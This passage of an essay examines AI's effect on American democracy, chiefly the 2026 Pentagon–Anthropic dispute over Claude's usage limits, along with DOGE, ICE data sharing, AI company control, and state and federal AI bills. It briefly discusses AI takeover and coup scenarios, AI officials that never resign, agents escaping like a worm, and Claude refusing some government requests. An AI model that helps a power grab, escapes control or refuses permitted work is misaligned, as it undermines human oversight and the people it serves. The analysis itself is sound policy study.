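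The protection that comes with a democracy's age is also uncertain, because it depends partly on judges, officials and soldiers expecting their colleagues to follow the rules. It would weaken if machines replaced many of these people, as in the coup scenarios.

Treisman warns that his forecasts hold only if past mechanisms continue to work. His estimates are therefore a reasonable starting point for the risk without transformative AI, but they don't measure how much AI would change that risk. If AI multiplied a yearly risk of 0.07 percent by ten, American democracy would still have about an 87 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If the 2025 ratings mean that the yearly risk was already 0.25 percent, the same tenfold increase would lower that chance to about 60 percent.

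Greater wealth might also make a lost democracy harder to recover. Przeworski and Limongi found that dictatorships became less stable as incomes rose to about $6,000, but more stable above that. But they had few rich dictatorships to study, and only 30 years of observations above $7,000, during which one dictatorship ended. If the pattern is real, wealth from AI would help preserve whichever kind of government was already in place.

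## Case evidence on AI, the American state and the AI companies

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the AI model Claude, and its developer, Anthropic, refused. The dispute is an example of what happens when a government relies on a private company's AI and dislikes its terms, which statistics about past democracies can't show. Both sides later had to give courts their emails and memos, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most disputes over AI in government.

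### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

#### Two limits on what Claude could do

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force.

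In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. For example, federal agencies have bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use such data to follow a few hundred people, while AI might reconstruct the movements of nearly everyone. A contract allowing all lawful uses would permit any use that legislators had not prohibited, including uses they had not foreseen.

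Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He later said its leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

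#### The supply-chain designation

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied conflicting views of Claude, as too dangerous for the military to use and as too important to do without.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting Anthropic off.

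On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked one designation while she considered the case. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

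#### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
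| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which existed only in the contract. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust a company that had criticised the Pentagon in the press. Lin held that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had no authority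 to order contractors to boycott it. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with future versions of Claude. Anthropic trains each new version to refuse certain tasks, and the military can't keep using an old one indefinitely. The judges wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also noted that Claude had sometimes refused requests from government users. Lin had found that in one such case the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem after learning of it.

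The majority had a reasonable point about new versions, since testing today's model reveals little about the next one. But every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, the secretary could designate any of them and would probably choose the one that had annoyed him. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, similarly warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

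Supporters of the government worry more about soldiers depending on a product that comes with conditions on its use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Technology companies worry that other companies could be treated as a risk next. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, argues that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what could make them count as a risk. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that seventeen former officials told the court the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

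#### The position in late 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

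In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon had already added models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to its general AI portal, alongside Google's (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

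Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were asking for access by June. This interest is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage American systems.

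#### Who can refuse whom

Anthropic was able to refuse the president, stay in business and win in one court. But its refusal didn't stop the military from obtaining AI without the two limits, because other companies would supply the military. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised its concerns.

Competition weakens the effect of a company's refusal. In an invented example, four companies could supply AI for some objectionable purpose, and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing. The government needs only one to agree, and the chance that all four refuse is about 6 percent. If the companies have seen a competitor punished and each is now only 20 percent likely to refuse, that chance falls to less than 0.2 percent. Having several suppliers therefore makes the companies' consciences a poor protection against the government, although it also protects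 the government from depending on a single company that may have hidden motives, as in some coup scenarios.

It is not obvious that a company should provide that protection. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, argues that the democratic process, not AI companies, should decide how governments use AI. He also thinks training models to refuse to help with a power grab will fail as a safeguard, because a model working on classified systems would rarely have enough information to tell that it was helping with one. He would rather give legislators, courts and journalists powerful AI so they can oversee the government.

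That is a strong objection to letting Amodei set military policy, but it depends on other institutions doing their job. The Pentagon's main rule on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons is a department directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite. If Congress put both limits into law, "all lawful uses" would exclude what they prohibit, and a company would not need to insist on them. Without such a law, Anthropic's contract was partly substituting for legislation, and the government has shown that it can replace the contractor.

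### AI inside the federal government

Schneier and Sanders report in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that federal agencies disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024. They argue that automation strengthens whoever is at the top of a government. A new president usually struggles to change how thousands of officials apply a rule, but could change an AI system's instructions in an afternoon. Events since 2025 partly support this argument. AI played a part, but presidential appointees gained most of their new control by dismissing people and demanding access to data.

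#### The Department of Government Efficiency

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut costs and modernise software. Federal employment fell by about a tenth that year, as roughly 317,000 people left and 68,000 joined. DOGE's defenders pointed to waste, including an estimated $162 billion that agencies had paid out improperly in the 2024 fiscal year. Its critics said the government was losing expertise and people who might have objected to illegal orders.

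DOGE used AI to help decide what to cut. In June 2025, ProPublica published an analysis of a tool that a DOGE engineer wrote to find unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Its errors came from poor design and haste, which would also be dangerous with a much better model.

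DOGE staff also sought access to personal records across the government. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share more of their unclassified data with each other, which he said would expose fraud. Someone who claims benefits in two states, for example, is easier to catch if officials can compare the records. Critics replied that Congress had passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate, partly to prevent the government from assembling files on its citizens.

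A federal judge barred DOGE staff from most personal Social Security records, but the Supreme Court let them back in in June 2025. In January 2026, the Justice Department corrected its statements to the courts and disclosed that a DOGE employee at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The agency had not found evidence that he gave the group any data. But the government had assured judges that it was controlling access to the records when it did not fully know what its staff were doing.

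#### Immigration enforcement

In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help the agency select people for deportation and track whether they had left. The government's case is that Congress has made these people deportable, and officers can't enforce the law without knowing who and where they are.

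ICE also asked the tax agency for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. For decades, the tax agency had encouraged people without legal status to pay taxes and had kept their information largely separate from immigration enforcement. A federal judge ruled in November 2025 that the agency had probably broken the law by sharing the addresses. This is a simple example of the problem with merging data, because people gave their addresses to file taxes and the government used them for immigration enforcement. Sharing the addresses may also reduce tax revenue if immigrants stop filing.

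Officials resisted both projects. The acting head of Social Security left in February 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to records, and the acting head of the tax agency resigned after the agreement with ICE. Neither departure stopped the sharing, but both alerted journalists and Congress to it. The Windows on Theory essay warns of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax officials who would never leak or resign if a president sent them after his opponents. Today's AI systems still need people to grant access to the data, so officials can still give some warning by leaking or resigning.

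The courts slowed some of these projects, but usually after officials had obtained the data. A judge can order an agency to stop using a file, but it's hard to verify that every copy is gone, especially if someone has used the file to train a model.

### Who controls the AI companies

It matters who decides whether an AI company helps or refuses a government. Anthropic published its structure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes two centres of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

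All the other shares together therefore carry 49.9 percent of the vote, so the founders' company would win even if every other shareholder voted against it. An investor who bought a tenth of those shares would have about 5 percent of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing this control. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

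This structure makes it easier for Anthropic to turn down money on principle. Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence that reinstating the full boycott could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and shareholders who cared only about profit might have preferred to give in. But the same structure would also protect the company's leaders if they used their power badly. The trustees could replace most of the board, but neither voters nor the customers and governments that depend on Claude choose the trustees.

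Other leading companies concentrate control in different ways. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI. Perhaps a few dozen people could decide what most of the best American models will and won't do. Their many disagreements are a better safeguard than the rules of any one company, though the Pentagon dispute shows how a government can exploit those disagreements.

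#### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The companies' disagreements carried over into the midterms. The political committee Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Meta planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI regulation.

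These sums total about $210 million, roughly 2 percent of the $9 billion or so that all sides spent on the 2022 federal midterms. Most voters would hardly have noticed. But the committees could concentrate their money on a few primaries, where turnout is low and a few million dollars can have a large effect. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Spending against one legislator can make others more reluctant to propose such a law, an effect that would not appear in the election results.

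Opposing donations also don't fully cancel out. Voters who wanted AI regulation had a wealthy company on their side in 2026 because Anthropic happened to agree with them. On a question where all the AI companies shared an interest, such as a tax on AI, they might all spend on the same side.

### State laws and federal bills

The states have acted first. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, a small sum for a company earning billions. New York's governor signed Bores's law that December, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

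The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states. He argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Critics replied that there was no federal law to replace the state laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

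This is federalism working as its defenders hope, but it protects against only some of the dangers. State laws can require companies to report dangerous accidents, but states generally have no power to regulate how the Pentagon or ICE uses AI. The protection is therefore weakest against misuse by the federal government.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

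- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

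All three proposals would give new powers to a department that answers to the president. A regulator that can block a dangerous model could also delay the model of a company that had refused the president something. This worry is more than theoretical, because in the Anthropic case officials took a law written to stop sabotage and used it against a company they had hoped to sign a contract with a day later. The proposals would be safer if a company could quickly appeal to a court and the regulator had to publish its evidence. But without any regulator, the public depends on the companies to judge their own models.

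The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their proposals. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Is the American government too slow?

A contrary worry is that the American government will do too little. In a series published by the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond described a default path on which AI changes society much faster than the government can adapt. He thought that American reforms would face delays from court challenges, union protests, slow procurement and the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most laws. Countries whose ministers control their departments more directly would reform sooner. Americans would turn to private schools, security and arbitration,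 and by the late 2030s the federal government would be little more than a collection of contracts with private companies.

Hammond made specific forecasts for 2024 to 2027. With about a year left, the record is mixed.

| Hammond's forecast | Events by December 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces the vast majority of online content | About half of new web articles in one large 2025 sample | Partly right |
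| News media and Hollywood fight AI | Newspapers and studios sued AI companies, though many also sold them licences | Right |
| Companies automate office work, with effects like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Wide adoption, and about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs since April 2023, mostly from less hiring | Partly right |
| AI agents escape and spread across computers like the Morris worm of 1988 | A marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents | Mostly wrong |
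| Governments rush to nationalise computing power and telecommunications | Private companies still own most of both in the United States and Europe | Wrong |
| Platforms restrict access and check that users are human | Many now check users' ages, mainly to protect children | Partly right |
| Science starts to accelerate | An OpenAI model refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry | Right |
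| Shared narratives break down and the public becomes confused and panicked | Public fear of AI grew, but losing candidates mostly accepted the 2026 results | Mostly wrong |

The figure for web articles comes from the marketing firm Graphite, and the one for jobs from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The Windows on Theory essay describes the geometry result. The scores are a matter of judgement, particularly in the last row, where Hammond gave no measure. His predictions about the technology and private companies scored best, and those about governments scored worst. He also dated some political changes too late. He expected Congress to panic about AI and the government to begin regulating frontier companies between 2028 and 2031, but legislators are already proposing to license models.

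Hammond's central claim about American government is half right. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, and the Pentagon still struggles to give its staff useful tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's rough guess, but it fits Hammond's picture of a state falling behind its own citizens.

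But the presidency has moved fast, although he assumed that the whole government would be slow. Trump and Hegseth announced the boycott of Anthropic within two hours of each other. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude from its systems was September 2, 180 days after March 6. The D.C. Circuit decided whether the designation was lawful 23 days after that deadline, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent most of the switch away from Claude.

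The Windows on Theory essay argues that AI could help an authoritarian government partly because legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive and might be unable to check it. Some of the procedures that Hammond blames for delay are checks that protect Americans from their president. Congress could reduce the problem without removing those checks by giving judges and its own investigators better AI, and by letting courts freeze an irreversible decision while they consider it.

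### How Denmark and China compare

Denmark has one of the highest democracy ratings in the world and no leading AI company, but it merges far more government data than the United States. Every resident has a personal number that links tax, health, housing and family records. In *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty International reported that the Danish benefits authority used up to 60 algorithms to flag possible fraud, drawing on data about where and with whom people lived. Amnesty called this mass surveillance and warned that it could discriminate against migrants and people with disabilities. The authority rejected that description and said caseworkers, not algorithms, made the decisions.

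Merging records and using software to flag people as suspicious are therefore general problems of capable states. Denmark differs from the United States more in who can stop a government that abuses these tools. The Danish parliament can remove the prime minister by a simple majority at any time, and most Danish governments lack a majority, so they have to negotiate with other parties. A prime minister who used the benefits database against the opposition could lose office within days. Removing an American president requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never removed one.

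Denmark is more exposed in another way, because its ministries depend on foreign technology. In 2025 its digital ministry began replacing some Microsoft products, partly to reduce that dependence. Danish voters can't change an American AI company's terms or stop an American president from pressuring the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. But European law would not have resolved it, because the European Union's AI Act exempts military uses. A Danish minister who wanted fewer restrictions would have to ask a foreign company and would have little leverage over it.

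Companies in China are much less able to refuse government demands. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. In October 2020, the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, and days later they stopped his company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history. Trump's threats against Anthropic resemble this, but Anthropic could sue, read the government's internal memos and get a judge to block the boycott while continuing to criticise the administration.

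The struggle between a president and private AI companies is the most distinctively American part of this evidence, because China's leaders can already command their companies and Denmark has no comparable ones. In the United States, the outcome depends on whether courts can act in time and whether at least some companies are willing to lose money. If the president gained reliable control over the companies, he would have more capable AI than any other leader and fewer people able to refuse him. If the companies could ignore him and Congress, a few dozen executives and trustees would make decisions that voters could not reverse.
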